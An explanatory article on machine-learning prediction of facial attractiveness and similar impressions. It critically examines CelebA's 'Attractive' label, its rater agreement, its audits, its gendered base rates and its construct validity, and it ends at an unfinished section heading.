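# Predicting attractiveness and other subjective traits from faces: validity and ethics

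## What is a model predicting when it rates a face?

Facial attractiveness prediction is a branch of computer vision in which researchers train software to give a face the rating that people would give it. The same methods apply to other judgments people make from photographs, such as how trustworthy or competent someone looks. This work dates to the mid-2000s. *DisFace3DNet* (Rao, Luximon and Zhang, 2026) lists digital character design, virtual hairstyle try-on and live video retouching among the uses of attractiveness prediction. Critics dispute what the scores measure and whether anyone should produce them.

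Much of the argument concerns CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs that a group at the Chinese University of Hong Kong released in 2015 for research on recognising facial attributes. It contains 202,599 images of 10,177 people, according to the catalogue of TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library. Each image is labelled true or false for 40 attributes. These include Bald, Eyeglasses and Smiling, as well as Big Nose, Chubby, Young and Attractive.

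### From a mark to a prediction

The first photograph in CelebA, 000001.jpg, shows a woman. Yumi's blog post *Welcome to CelebA* reproduces the start of the attribute file, where this photograph has a 1 (present) under Attractive, Smiling, Wearing Earrings and Young, and a −1 (absent) under Bald and Big Nose. The 1 under Attractive is a *label*, an answer that someone has attached to an example so that a model can learn from it. A professional labelling company provided this one.

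Her photograph belongs to the 162,770 images that CelebA's makers set aside for training. Another 19,867 serve for tuning and 19,962 for the final test. A *classifier* is a model that sorts inputs into categories, in this case "attractive" and "not attractive". A typical one turns the pixels of the photograph into a single number p between 0 and 1, and the training procedure compares p with the label by means of a loss, a number that grows as the two move apart. The usual choice is cross-entropy:

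loss = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

where y is 1 if the label is true and 0 if it is false. For 000001.jpg y is 1, so the loss is simply −log p. If the untrained network outputs 0.6, the loss is 0.51; at 0.9 it would be 0.11. The procedure therefore shifts the network's internal weights a little in the direction that raises p, moves on to other photographs, and repeats this many thousands of times. Had the rater chosen "false", an output of 0.9 would have cost 2.30, and the same pixels would have pushed the weights the other way. Apart from the pixels, nothing about the woman enters the calculation except the mark.

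Liu, Luo and colleagues (2014) built a longer pipeline on the same principle in *Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild*, the paper that introduced CelebA. One network finds the face in the image. Another, first trained to tell about 8,000 celebrities apart, converts the face into a list of features. Simpler classifiers then predict each attribute from those features. Every stage that involves attributes is trained to predict the marks.

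An output of 0.9 is an estimate of how likely a face is to be labelled "attractive", though it is easy to read it as "very attractive". Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, trained a recent vision network on the labels of a high-resolution version of CelebA and used its output as a scale from least to most attractive. This assumes that the faces the network is most confident are labelled attractive are also the faces people like best. That may well hold on average, but yes-or-no labels cannot confirm it.

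### What the scores mean

*Accuracy* is the share of test photographs on which the classifier's answer agrees with the label. Liu and colleagues reported 81% for Attractive and 99% for Eyeglasses. The test set had about 20,000 photographs, so the classifier agreed with the Attractive label on roughly 16,000. Readers cannot tell from this figure whether the model or the rater judged better on the other 4,000.

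Accuracy is hard to interpret without the *base rate*, the share of examples that carry a given label. Only 2.24% of CelebA's photographs are labeled Bald, so a program that always answered "not bald" would be about 98% accurate. For Attractive, the base rate is 51.25%, so always giving the more common answer would be only about 51% accurate.

*Server, server in the cloud. Who is the fairest in the crowd?* (2017) describes a simple network that seemed to learn most attributes well, while Attractive remained "essentially unlearnable". Comparing its results with the base rates suggests that this difference reflects how common each attribute is in the data.

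| Attribute | Share marked true | Accuracy of always giving the commoner answer | Simple network, 2017 | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attractive | 51.3% | 51.3% | 50.0–51.5% | 81% |
| Young | 77.4% | 77.4% | 78.1% | 87% |
| Eyeglasses | 6.5% | 93.5% | 93.3% | 99% |
| Chubby | 5.8% | 94.2% | 94.3% | 91% |
| Bald | 2.2% | 97.8% | 97.8% | 98% |

The simple network had apparently learned almost nothing about any of these attributes. This was visible only on Attractive, where giving every face the same answer scores badly. A larger network in the same paper reached 76%. Liu and colleagues' own score for Chubby is lower than giving every face the same answer would achieve.

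One remedy is balanced accuracy, which averages a classifier's accuracy on the photographs labelled "true" with its accuracy on those labelled "false". *CASL* (2026), a paper on interpreting image generators, reports a classifier that is 99.0% accurate on Bald but misses about a third of the people labelled "bald", which gives it a balanced accuracy of 83.9%. On Attractive, the same classifier's ordinary accuracy is 82.0% and its balanced accuracy is 81.9%. The overall base rate therefore doesn't explain the figures for Attractive, and classifiers do learn something about how CelebA's raters marked faces.

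The models may still learn something fairly crude. Base rates can differ sharply between groups, and *Through a fair looking-glass* (2022) reports them by perceived sex, the male or female category that raters assigned from the photograph. In the training set, 67.91% of women's images are marked "attractive", against 27.93% of men's. By these figures, a rule that called every woman attractive and every man unattractive would agree with about 70% of the marks. That is well over half of the improvement that Liu and colleagues' network, at 81%, makes over giving every face the same answer. The figures don't show whether their network uses such a rule.

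Other datasets use graded scores instead of true-or-false labels. For these, researchers usually report *correlation*, which ranges from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together along a straight line. If raters give three faces average scores of 2, 3 and 4, and a model outputs 1, 2 and 3, the correlation is 1, even though every output is one point too low. A high correlation means the model orders and spaces the faces much as the raters' averages do.

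One face may average 3 because every rater gave it a 3, and another because half the raters gave it a 1 and half a 5. A *beauty-score model* learns to predict the average, so its target is the same for both faces.

### Three kinds of target

CelebA stores Eyeglasses and Attractive in the same format, and a network learns both by the same procedure, but the two labels differ in what would make an answer wrong.

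Eyeglasses are a visible attribute. If a model outputs "true" for a man who isn't wearing any, anyone can confirm the error by looking at the photograph again. The same check exposes the raters' mistakes. In *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values*, Wu, Bezold and colleagues (2022) had two people re-examine 500 images labeled "eyeglasses" and found that 3% of the labels were wrong. Some cases are borderline, such as glasses pushed up onto the head, but a sharper definition resolves most of them.

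Attractiveness and apparent trustworthiness are impressions, meaning what observers think of a person from the face. Mannering and colleagues collected both by asking 47 participants to rate faces from 0 to 100. If one participant rates a face 70 for trustworthiness, nothing else in the photograph can show whether 70 is correct. A model that predicts 40 is wrong about that participant but may be right about another. An impression score can only be checked against what some group of people thinks, so a claim about a score is incomplete unless it names the group. Rao and colleagues state this limit for their own model, whose scores describe average ratings within the population and rating context of the dataset they used.

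Labels for impressions can contain mistakes, since a tired rater may press the wrong key, but the mistakes are hard to find. Wu and colleagues estimated error rates only for the 12 attributes on which two annotators had agreed at least 95% of the time, and Attractive was not one of them. An auditor who disagrees with the label on 000001.jpg is giving a second opinion rather than correcting an error.

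Perceptual research links attractiveness ratings to facial shape, skin, and how close a face is to the average. These findings are about what causes people's judgments, and researchers test them against those judgments. If people stopped finding symmetrical faces attractive, psychologists would drop the theory that symmetry is attractive rather than conclude that everyone had become mistaken about beauty. A model can predict an impression more easily when it is stable and widely shared, but it is still predicting an impression.

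Trustworthiness is an inner trait, judged by conduct such as whether a person repays a loan or keeps a confidence. A model could reproduce raters' trustworthiness scores perfectly, and a lender using it could still turn away a man who would have repaid. His score would accurately predict the impression his face makes on raters but be wrong about whether he is trustworthy. To support a claim about the trait, a developer would need records of how the people in the photographs actually behaved, rather than ratings of their faces.

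Some of CelebA's attributes fall between these categories because they record impressions of facts that have better sources than a photo. A passport could confirm a person's age, but the raters who marked people as Young had only a picture. The attribute Male likewise records perceived sex.

In psychology, a *construct* is something we want to measure but cannot observe directly, such as attractiveness or honesty. *Reliability* is how closely repeated measurements, or different raters, agree. Wu and colleagues' two annotators disagreed about Eyeglasses on 3 of 1,000 photographs and about Attractive on 377. *Construct validity* is how well a measurement captures the construct it is named after, rather than something else. Measuring head circumference with a tape is reliable because it gives nearly the same result every time, but it has almost no validity as a test of intelligence.

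Mannering and colleagues studied "preference models", which learn from people's choices between pictures and which developers of image generators use to score the quality of generated images. Participants asked to rank faces purely by image quality still tended to favour the faces they found attractive, even when comparing two real photographs. The models showed a similar bias. When the researchers edited faces along each of CelebA's 40 attributes, Attractive was the attribute most strongly correlated with the score in four of the five models they tested, with correlations between 0.49 and 0.68. A score that developers treat as a measure of image quality therefore partly measures attractiveness. High accuracy would not reveal this, because a model can match its labels perfectly even when the labels don't measure the intended construct.

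### From 92 faces to general-purpose models

The early landmark is *Facial Attractiveness* (2006), a Tel Aviv University study by Yael Eisenthal, Gideon Dror and Eytan Ruppin. They used two sets of 92 photographs each, the first rated by 28 men and women. They tried to predict the average ratings both from measured facial proportions and from the images themselves, using statistical methods such as scoring a new face by its resemblance to faces already rated. Their best predictor reached a correlation of 0.65 with the average human rating. *Server, server in the cloud* reports this as 65% accuracy, but a correlation of 0.65 means that the predictions account for about 42% of the variation in the ratings, not that 65% of them were correct.

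In the same year, Kagian, Dror and colleagues (2006) combined many measurements of facial geometry, colour and texture in *A Humanlike Predictor of Facial Attractiveness*, and their predictions came markedly closer to the human averages. Their model was still predicting the mean opinion of a panel.

CelebA contains more than 200,000 face photographs, compared with fewer than 200 in the earlier work, and labels each one as attractive or not instead of giving it an average score. Attractiveness was also less central to CelebA, as one of 40 attributes that Liu and colleagues intended to help software verify, identify and retrieve faces.

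Other work continued to predict graded scores, much of it using SCUT-FBP5500, a 2018 dataset of 5,500 Asian and Caucasian faces with average ratings from 1 to 5. Rao and colleagues compare about two dozen models on it. The best model's scores have a correlation of 0.939 with the average ratings and are off by 0.18 points on average. Their own model reaches 0.890, but they accept the lower correlation so that it can break each score down into parts such as skin, hair and facial shape.

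Most recently, multimodal models, the general-purpose systems behind chat assistants that accept images as well as text, have let people request a rating without training a model. Their answers about visible attributes are easy to check. *FaceBench* (2025) tested such models on dozens of facial attributes and found accuracies from 22%, for one model's descriptions of lips, to 100%, for spotting face masks. A rating of someone's looks can't be checked in the same way until the person asking decides whose opinion should count as correct.

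These models have also begun to supply labels. Rao and colleagues needed a score for each of seven components of a picture, including facial shape, skin and lighting, but thought human raters would struggle to score them separately. They had OpenAI's GPT-5.5 score all 5,500 photographs, then trained their model on those scores along with the human ratings. When they later asked 20 people to compare pairs of faces, the choices supported the model's ordering for shape, skin and hair, but agreement on expression was weak. Part of their model's training target comes from whatever mixture of human judgments GPT-5.5 learned from, rather than from an identifiable panel of raters.

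## How far do people agree on who is attractive?

A beauty-score model is trained to predict the average of a panel's ratings. The more people agree, the more this average reveals about any one person's opinion. If a new panel of similar people rates the same faces, its averages will put them in nearly the same order, but individual raters agree much less. *Facial attractiveness* (Thornhill and Gangestad, 1999) puts the typical correlation between two raters at 0.3 to 0.5. At 0.4, one person's ratings account for only 16% of the variation in another's.

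Agreement can be low because people are inconsistent as well as because their tastes differ. A rater who gives a face a 5 today may give it a 4 next week. If raters' first and second scores correlated at only 0.4, a correlation of 0.4 between two different people would be about as high as one could expect, and taste would be almost entirely shared. To separate taste from inconsistency, researchers need to have each rater score each face at least twice.

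### Splitting a rating into parts

Hönekopp (2006), in *Once More*, did this in three experiments in Germany, with a week between the two sessions. His method treats each rating as a sum:

rating = overall average + face + rater + pairing of face and rater + noise

He illustrates the terms with three faces whose average scores are 3, 4 and 5, which are differences between faces. Jessica scores them 1, 2 and 3. She ranks them as the panel does but scores each one two points lower, which is a difference between raters. Anne scores them 3, 4 and 7, so she likes the last face, Mary's, much more than other people do. If she does so again a week later, most of the gap comes from how Anne in particular responds to Mary's face; otherwise, it was noise.

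Over a whole experiment, one can estimate how much each term adds to the variance, or spread, of the ratings. The variance due to faces measures *shared taste*, the part of the judgments on which raters agree. The variance due to pairings measures *private taste*, the part peculiar to each rater. In Hönekopp's first experiment faces contributed 34.0% of the variance and pairings 32.7%, so

private share = 32.7 / (32.7 + 34.0) = 0.49

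Differences in raters' average scores are harder to interpret. A rater who gives low scores may find people less attractive than others do, or may just use the low end of the scale. Counting these differences as private taste raises its share to 0.57. Hönekopp's third experiment supports counting at least some of them. Raters who gave higher average scores also tended to look at the faces for longer, which suggests that they did like the faces more, although the correlations were small (0.23 to 0.31).

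*Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation* (Leder, Goller and colleagues, 2016) repeated the procedure in Vienna with women rating 100 men's faces. The table gives the percentage of variance from each source. The lower figure for the private share excludes differences between raters, and the higher one includes them.

| Experiment | Face | Pairing | Rater | Everything else | Private share |
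|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hönekopp 1: white faces and raters | 34.0 | 32.7 | 12.6 | 20.7 | 49–57% |
| Hönekopp 2: Asian, Black and white faces and raters | 26.3 | 33.3 | 15.2 | 25.2 | 56–65% |
| Hönekopp 3: white faces, 100 student raters | 32.9 | 25.8 | 18.5 | 22.8 | 44–57% |
| Leder and colleagues: men's faces, women raters | 44.7 | 25.7 | 9.9 | 19.7 | 36–44% |

Other work gives similar figures. Laura Germine, Jeremy Wilmer and their colleagues ran an online test that drew more than 35,000 participants. They estimated, according to Medical News Today, that an individual's taste is about 50% in agreement with other people's. The team also compared twins and traced individual differences in taste mainly to environment rather than genes. *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* (Kramer, Mileva and Ritchie, 2018) used photographs of celebrities, so it is the study closest to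 CelebA. Ten students rated 200 photographs twice for attractiveness. Shared taste made up 69% of the stable variance for celebrities the students didn't know and 58% for those they did. The corresponding figures were 82% and 87% when other students rated how old the people looked, and 59% and 45% when they rated trustworthiness.

All of these studies used photographs. *How subjective is attractiveness?*, a forum post, analyses data from speed-dating events, where people rated partners they had just met. In this analysis, group consensus accounted for about 60% of the power to predict whether someone wanted to see a partner again, and individual departures from the consensus accounted for 40%. This is a different measure, and conversation will have affected the ratings, but the split is much the same as in the photograph studies.

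The estimates vary partly because the private share depends on which faces the researchers choose. When Hönekopp reanalysed his data using only the faces with middling average scores, the private share rose to 0.84, and with only the highest and lowest quarters it fell to 0.35. The variance from private taste was nearly the same in both sets, but the faces' average scores were further apart in the second. Leder and colleagues deliberately chose faces that varied widely in attractiveness, and Kramer and colleagues' celebrities ranged from about 20 to 70 years old, so both studies would tend to find more shared taste.

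For faces as varied as those people ordinarily meet, between a third and three-fifths of stable taste seems to be private. This is enough to produce large disagreements about individual faces. In Hönekopp's second experiment, the face with the highest average rating was the favourite of at least one rater, while another ranked it 30th out of 60. Nearly every face in the three experiments received rankings that were similarly far apart.

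### Why the average is so stable

Averaging removes most of this disagreement. Private tastes point in different directions, so they largely cancel out when a researcher takes the mean of many raters, while shared taste remains. The Spearman–Brown formula describes how quickly this happens. If two raters correlate at r on average, then the mean of k raters has a reliability of

k × r / [1 + (k − 1) × r]

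Reliability here is the expected correlation between this panel's average ratings and those of another panel of the same size. If r is 0.35, towards the lower end of Thornhill and Gangestad's range, 60 raters give a reliability of 21 / 21.65, or about 0.97. Ten raters give 0.84.

The individual raters still agree no more than before. Another rater's scores would correlate at only about 0.58 with the mean of those 60, so the mean would account for about a third of the variation in that person's ratings. A beauty-score model that reproduced the panel's averages perfectly would predict that person's ratings no better. If the scores follow a bell curve, two of these raters choosing the more attractive of two random faces would pick the same one about 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

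Psychologists usually report the reliability of the average as *Cronbach's alpha*. With enough raters, alpha can be high even when they agree little, though many psychologists have read a high alpha as a sign that people agree. Hönekopp points out that 80 raters who correlate at only 0.10 would have an alpha of 0.90. Kramer and colleagues asked ten students how much each celebrity resembled the student's own mother or father, so each student should have answered differently. For the unfamiliar faces, the average correlation between two students was 0.08, but alpha was 0.48. By the Spearman–Brown formula, alpha would be about 0.87 with 80 students.

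Hönekopp mainly criticizes the claim that standards of beauty are largely shared. In *Maxims or Myths of Beauty?*, Langlois, Kalakanis and colleagues (2000) had used reliability coefficients to test agreement in a set of meta-analyses, and concluded that raters agree about who is attractive. Hönekopp considers such statements true but misleading, like telling a child that a zoo is a place where many children eat ice cream. It would be equally true to call standards of beauty largely private.

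Average ratings are reliable enough for a psychologist to test whether larger eyes raise a face's average score. But predicting whether a particular person will find a face attractive requires knowing how much individuals agree, which Cronbach's alpha doesn't measure.

### Agreement across cultures

Langlois and colleagues found that raters agree across cultures as well as within them. This counts against the view, which they trace to Darwin, that each culture has its own standard of beauty. Kramer and colleagues describe a demanding test in which Americans and the Tsimane, an isolated people in the Bolivian Amazon, rated each other's faces. Agreement on attractiveness was fairly high both within and between the two groups. Rhodes (2006), in *The Evolutionary Psychology of Facial Beauty*, adds that preferences emerge early in development, which is hard to explain if people learn them entirely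 from their culture.

Average ratings from different cultures can also agree much more closely than individual ratings do. Suppose the ratings of two people from the same culture correlate at 0.35, and those of two people from different cultures at 0.30. The average ratings from panels of 60 people in each culture would then correlate at about 0.83. A researcher could fairly report strong agreement between the cultures, although any two individuals, from the same culture or not, would often disagree.

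Hönekopp's second experiment compares disagreement between racial groups with disagreement within them. About ten Asian, ten Black and ten white raters scored faces from all three groups. They favoured faces of their own race only slightly, giving them an average of 3.5 on a seven-point scale, against 3.3 for other faces. The private share was 7 percentage points higher than in the all-white first experiment, so differences between groups added fairly little to the disagreement within a single group. However, the raters were few and all lived in Germany, so the result may understate how much people differ across the world.

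Friends and relatives agree more closely than strangers do on which faces are attractive, according to a 2007 study by Bronstad and Russell described in Mind Hacks' *Social influences on the beautiful face* (2008). Researchers whose raters are similar to one another may therefore overestimate how much people in general agree.

### Who labelled CelebA?

This matters for CelebA because little is known about its raters. Wu and colleagues point out that Liu and colleagues mentioned a professional labelling company but did not describe the procedure or estimate how consistent or accurate the labels were.

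*Server, server in the cloud. Who is the fairest in the crowd?* gives a little more information, drawn from about a dozen emails exchanged in 2017 with Ziwei Liu, one of CelebA's makers. According to these emails, 50 paid men and women aged 20 to 30, from mainland China, labelled the images over three months. The paper calculates that each worker must have labelled about 70 images an hour, at eight hours a day, but this doesn't follow from its figures. If one person labelled each image, 50 people working every day for three months would have needed to label fewer than six an hour. The higher rate would be right if about 12 people had labelled each image, but the paper doesn't suggest that this happened.

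The labellers were thus all young adults from one country, judging celebrities from around the world. The cross-cultural research suggests that a panel from elsewhere would give broadly similar ratings on average. But CelebA's labels may not be averages. If only one worker labelled each photograph, that worker's personal taste affected the label and was not averaged out.

We also don't know what the company asked its workers to judge. Leder and colleagues told half of their participants to follow their own taste and the other half to rate the faces as other people would. The two groups ranked the faces in almost the same order, with a correlation of 0.98 between their average ratings. But the group predicting other people's opinions gave higher scores, averaging 3.79 against 2.97 on a seven-point scale. A change in wording could therefore have moved many photographs from "not attractive"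 to "attractive" without changing how the workers ranked them.

The more factual labels in CelebA give some idea of how carefully it was labelled. Lingenfelter (2021), in *Face Captioning Using Prominent Feature Recognition*, found that 6.78% of its images have contradictory labels, such as both straight hair and wavy hair. For each of seven attributes with fairly clear definitions, Lingenfelter also rechecked 400 images marked true and 400 marked false. Of the 400 people marked as wearing a necktie, 56 were not. All 56 were men, most in a collared shirt and coat. Lingenfelter suspects that the labellers misunderstood a set of reference pictures, since random mistakes would not follow such a pattern.

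Wu and colleagues' own audit found that 43% of the "bald" labels and 57% of the "goatee" labels were wrong. The two audits can be compared closely on one attribute, and both found that about 21% of the people labelled as not having their mouth slightly open did have it open. Nobody can check the Attractive labels this way, but the audits make it plausible that the labellers followed their own conventions. If the company supplied reference pictures for Attractive too, the labels may partly reflect the taste of whoever chose the pictures.

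### Two annotators and 1,000 photographs

Wu and colleagues picked 1,000 photographs at random from CelebA and had two annotators label them independently. The annotators disagreed about Attractive on 377 photographs. They disagreed more often on five other attributes, including High Cheekbones (512 photographs), Pointy Nose (490) and Oval Face (466). All five describe the shape of facial features, so poor agreement isn't confined to matters of taste. It also arises when an attribute isn't precisely defined, such as when nobody has specified how high cheekbones must be to count as high.

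The annotators agreed on 62.3% of the photographs for Attractive, but they would have agreed on many of them by guessing. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this. It is 0 when two raters agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they agree completely:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Wu and colleagues report the number of disagreements but not how often each annotator answered "attractive", so calculating chance agreement requires an assumption. If both annotators called half of the faces attractive, roughly the share in CelebA's labels, they would agree by chance 50% of the time. The observed agreement of 62.3% then gives a kappa of (0.623 − 0.5) / 0.5, or about 0.25.

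The two annotators apparently disagreed about as much as any two people do, although a kappa of 0.25 looks poor. Suppose each annotator's impressions of how attractive the faces are follow a bell curve, and each annotator answers "attractive" for the top half. Agreement on 62.3% of the faces would then correspond to a correlation of about 0.38 between their impressions, which is well within Thornhill and Gangestad's range.

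Both calculations depend on the even split. If one annotator called 69% of the faces attractive and the other only 31%, they could disagree on about 38% of the photographs even if they ranked all 1,000 faces in the same order. Kappa would then be about 0.34, and the disagreement would come entirely from their different thresholds for calling a face attractive. The same thing happened in Jessica's case, but here the yes-or-no labels hide it.

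A thousand photographs are enough to measure how often these two annotators disagree, to within about three percentage points. But another pair might agree much more or much less, and the experiment doesn't show how typical this pair was. Neither annotator labelled the photographs a second time, so the experiment also can't separate personal taste from inconsistency. Two people are far too few to show whether men and women, or people of different ages or countries, have different thresholds for calling someone attractive.

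In *Can Vision-Language Models Replace Human Annotators*, Lu and Zhong (2024) had LLaVA-NeXT, an open multimodal model, label 1,000 images from CelebA. It matched the dataset's original Attractive label on 591 of them. Two human reviewers then considered the other 409, and the resulting labels matched CelebA's on 298 and the model's on 111.

That is 73% support for the original labels, somewhat higher than the agreement between Wu and colleagues' annotators. The figure is hard to generalise from because the reviewers saw only photographs on which the model and CelebA differed. If the model labelled far too many people attractive, for example, many of the disagreements would have been easy to settle. Still, the result suggests that CelebA's labels partly match other people's judgment.

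### Why CelebA agrees with itself

CelebA's images came from the web, and some pictures appear twice with slight differences in editing. Wu and colleagues used face-recognition software to find likely duplicates and then checked them by eye, which left 5,068 pairs. In 482 of these (9.5%), one copy is labeled "attractive" and the other is not.

Of the photographs in these pairs, 55.7% are labelled "attractive". Random labels in that proportion would differ between the two copies in 2 × 0.557 × 0.443, or about 49%, of the pairs. The observed rate is 0.193 times this, which matches the inconsistency score that Wu and colleagues report. They describe the denominator as the number of pairs expected to *agree* by chance, but their numbers fit the number expected to disagree. For Attractive, the two are so close that the mix-up would hardly matter. For Eyeglasses, dividing by expected disagreement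 gives their published score of 0.022, whereas dividing by expected agreement would give 0.002.

Subtracting the score from 1 gives a version of kappa, here about 0.81. CelebA's labels therefore agree with each other far better than the two annotators' labels did (0.25). The simplest explanation is that the same worker often labelled both copies. Two labels from one person reflect the same private taste, so they agree more often than labels from two people with different tastes.

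Even this may not be enough to explain why CelebA's duplicates match in 90.5% of cases. When Hönekopp's first group of raters repeated the task after a week, their ratings correlated with their earlier ones at 0.74. The correlation was 0.78 for Kramer and colleagues' students, who rated unfamiliar celebrities twice in one session. On the same bell-curve assumptions as before, people this consistent would give the same yes-or-no answer to a repeated photograph only 77% to 79% of the time.

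Majority voting could produce such stable labels. But if individual workers agreed only as much as Wu and colleagues' annotators, two separate panels would each need about 55 voters for their majority labels to match this often, and CelebA had only 50 workers. A smaller panel might be enough if the same people voted on both copies, but even ten votes per photograph on each of the 40 attributes would have required every worker to make more than one decision every two seconds, eight hours a day for three months.

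It seems more likely that the workers did not judge the two copies afresh. They may have labelled all of a celebrity's photographs in one batch, remembered their earlier answer, or copied labels from one picture to the next. Lingenfelter's thesis provides some evidence for this, reporting an average kappa of 0.514 for Attractive between labels on different photographs of the same person. If chance agreement is again about 50%, two photographs of one celebrity have the same label roughly 76% of the time. Wu and colleagues' annotators agreed only 62% of the time on the same photograph. If independent workers with ordinary differences in taste had labelled a celebrity's pictures, agreement across different pictures should have been below 62%.

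Other explanations are possible. The workers may have recognised the celebrities and judged the person rather than the picture. They may have shared a clearer definition of "attractive" than Wu and colleagues' annotators. They may also have seen the full photographs, with clothes and setting, while those annotators saw cropped faces. Nobody can tell how much each factor contributed without the company's records.

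In the same comparison, two photographs of one celebrity have opposite Attractive labels in about a quarter of cases. Some of this is reasonable, since people look better in some pictures than in others, and Kramer and colleagues note that the choice of photograph strongly influences how raters judge a face. A low kappa is therefore not always a fault. Smiling has a kappa of only 0.255, because people smile in some photographs and not in others. But the shape of a person's face changes much less, and Oval Face still has a kappa of only 0.388, lower than that of Attractive. Lingenfelter and Hand, in *Improving Evaluation of Facial Attribute Prediction Models*, conclude that almost all of CelebA's labels are inconsistent across images of the same person, and that researchers may need a new dataset. For Attractive, such a dataset would have to keep several independent answers for each photograph,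 with a code for the rater who gave each one. CelebA stores only one label per photograph, so nobody can tell how many people would have disagreed with it.

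## What does CelebA's attractiveness label measure?

CelebA's Attractive labels are fairly consistent. When a photograph appears in the dataset twice, the two copies have the same label about nine times out of ten. But the labels could still be measuring something other than attractiveness, such as youth, makeup or how flattering the photograph is.

Social scientists have methods for finding out what a label measures, which Jacobs and Wallach (2019) adapted for computer science in *Measurement and Fairness*. Developers can't directly observe a construct such as a teacher's effectiveness, so they need an *operationalisation*, a way of inferring it from things they can observe. Every operationalisation rests on assumptions, and Jacobs and Wallach argue that many of the unfair results people attribute to algorithms come from assumptions that nobody tested.

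One of their examples is software that selects American patients for extra medical care. The developers wanted to find the patients with the greatest needs, but had the software predict the cost of each patient's care. Black patients had less access to care, so their care had cost less than that of equally ill white patients. A model like this can therefore choose the wrong patients even if it predicts costs accurately. In one such model, only 18% of the selected patients were Black.

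The corresponding assumption for CelebA is that a person is attractive if a worker marked the photograph "attractive". A more realistic description would be that the worker answers "true" when

shared impression + worker's private taste + effects of the photograph > worker's threshold

Anyone who treats CelebA's attractiveness label as a fact about the face is assuming that the workers' personal tastes and the particular photograph had little effect on the label, and that every worker applied the same threshold to everyone.

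Jacobs and Wallach distinguish seven kinds of construct validity, each a matter of degree. Other researchers still use the scheme. For example, *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies it to language models that act as judges. The table restates the seven kinds as questions about CelebA.

| Validity | Question about the Attractive label | Tests so far |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the labels look plausible? | Informal inspection |
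| Content | Do they cover what "attractive" means, and only that? | No definition to test against |
| Convergent | Do they match other measurements of attractiveness? | Small relabelling exercises |
| Discriminant | Do they follow other things more closely than they should? | Several analyses of the other 39 labels |
| Predictive | Do they predict related facts from outside the dataset? | Apparently none |
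| Hypothesis | Do they fit what researchers already believe about attractiveness? | A test for a double standard of ageing |
| Consequential | What happens when people use them? | Scattered observations |

### Plausibility and definition

*Server, server in the cloud* reproduces some photographs labeled attractive and some labeled not attractive, and says that several seem miscategorized. This is a test of face validity, which Jacobs and Wallach consider necessary but subjective. The test is especially weak for an impression such as attractiveness, because disagreement may reflect only a difference in taste.

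Content validity depends on what "attractive" means. It could describe someone who appeals to the worker, someone who would appeal to most people, or someone who looks good in this particular picture. Jacobs and Wallach ask developers to at least state which meaning they are measuring when a construct has several reasonable ones. Liu and colleagues did not, so later users have had to choose. *Fairness GAN* (2018), a paper on removing bias from training data, assumes that the label represents the worker's judgment of how attractive the celebrity is. This is the easiest reading to defend, but it doesn't settle whether the workers compared men with other men or with everybody.

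The definition also determines what should influence the label. Makeup and sharp focus matter to whether a picture is attractive, but much less to whether the face in it is. The yes-or-no format is a problem under any definition, because a face that barely passed a worker's threshold gets the same label as the one the worker liked best.

### Comparison with other people's judgments

The natural test of convergent validity is to have a large panel rate CelebA's photographs and compare the average ratings with the labels. CelebA's auditors have not done this. The closest they have come is a check for *MAAD-Face* (2020), a dataset of 3.3 million face images. Three evaluators re-judged 100 CelebA photographs for each attribute, half labeled true and half false.

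For Attractive, the evaluators agreed with 81 of the 100 labels. The published precision and recall imply that they accepted 37 of the 50 "attractive" labels and 44 of the 50 "not attractive" ones. This gives a kappa of 0.62, well above the 0.25 or so for Wu and colleagues' two annotators. The difference is hard to explain, though the evaluators may have been inclined to agree if they knew how the photographs had been labelled. They gave about 16,000 answers across three datasets, which is only one per photograph for each attribute, so the comparison doesn't average out private taste. With 100 photographs, the margin of error on the 81% agreement is about eight percentage points.

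MAAD-Face also trained a classifier on CelebA's labels, applied it to new photographs and kept only its more confident predictions. The evaluators agreed with all 100 of the resulting Attractive labels they checked. CelebA's labels therefore contain a pattern that other people recognise, at least in clear cases. But leaving out the doubtful cases makes agreement look better, as it did when Hönekopp analysed only the faces with the highest and lowest ratings.

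This kind of agreement also can't show what the pattern is. Jacobs and Wallach warn that two measurements with the same flaw will confirm each other. If the workers and the evaluators both responded mainly to makeup, that would be why they agreed about who was attractive.

### How much do the other labels reveal?

Discriminant validity is the easiest kind to test, because CelebA has 39 other labels for every photograph. One of them, Male, gives the person's perceived sex. (From here on, "women" and "men" refer to these perceived categories.)

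The label counts give a closer figure for the rule "women are attractive, men are not", which is right about 70% of the time. Dataset Ninja, an online catalogue of datasets, counts 84,434 images marked Male, which leaves 118,165 images of women. If the training-set shares in *Through a fair looking-glass* (67.91% of women's images marked attractive and 27.93% of men's) hold for the whole dataset, about 80,200 images show women marked attractive and about 60,900 show men marked not attractive. The rule would be right about both groups:

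accuracy = (80,200 + 60,900) / 202,599 = 0.696

These estimates agree with the other published figures. They imply that 103,800 images are marked attractive, close to Dataset Ninja's count of 103,833, and that women appear in 77% of them, the same share that *Implicit Diversity in Image Summarization* (2019) reports.

In *From face images and attributes to attributes*, Torfason, Agustsson and colleagues (2017) tested how well the other 39 labels together predict the attractiveness label. They trained one classifier on the labels alone and others on the images. The table shows their results alongside the one-rule estimate.

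| Information used | Accuracy on Attractive |
|---|---|
| None (always the commoner answer) | 50.4% |
| Perceived sex (one rule, whole dataset) | 69.6% |
| The other 39 labels | 78.2% |
| Features that a neural network extracted from the image | 81.0% |
| Those features, hand-designed image features and the 39 labels | 82.6% |

The labels-only classifier achieved 91% of the image network's improvement over always giving the same answer. Park and He (2026), in *Gendered Double Standards in CelebA*, repeated the labels-only test with a more flexible method and reached 79% accuracy on a different set of 40,520 images. Torfason and colleagues also list six earlier image models with accuracies between 77% and 81%, so some were less accurate than a labels-only classifier. Combining image features with the labels adds little accuracy, which suggests that the two contain much the same information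 about Attractive.

The workers didn't necessarily judge attractiveness by going through these attributes. Many of the other labels, such as Young and Oval Face, are impressions too. If one worker filled in all 40 attributes for a photograph, liking the face may have made that worker more likely to mark it as young or oval. The other labels would then reflect the worker's opinion as well as the face. An image classifier could also reach a similar score by relying on different clues.

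### Was the label independent after all?

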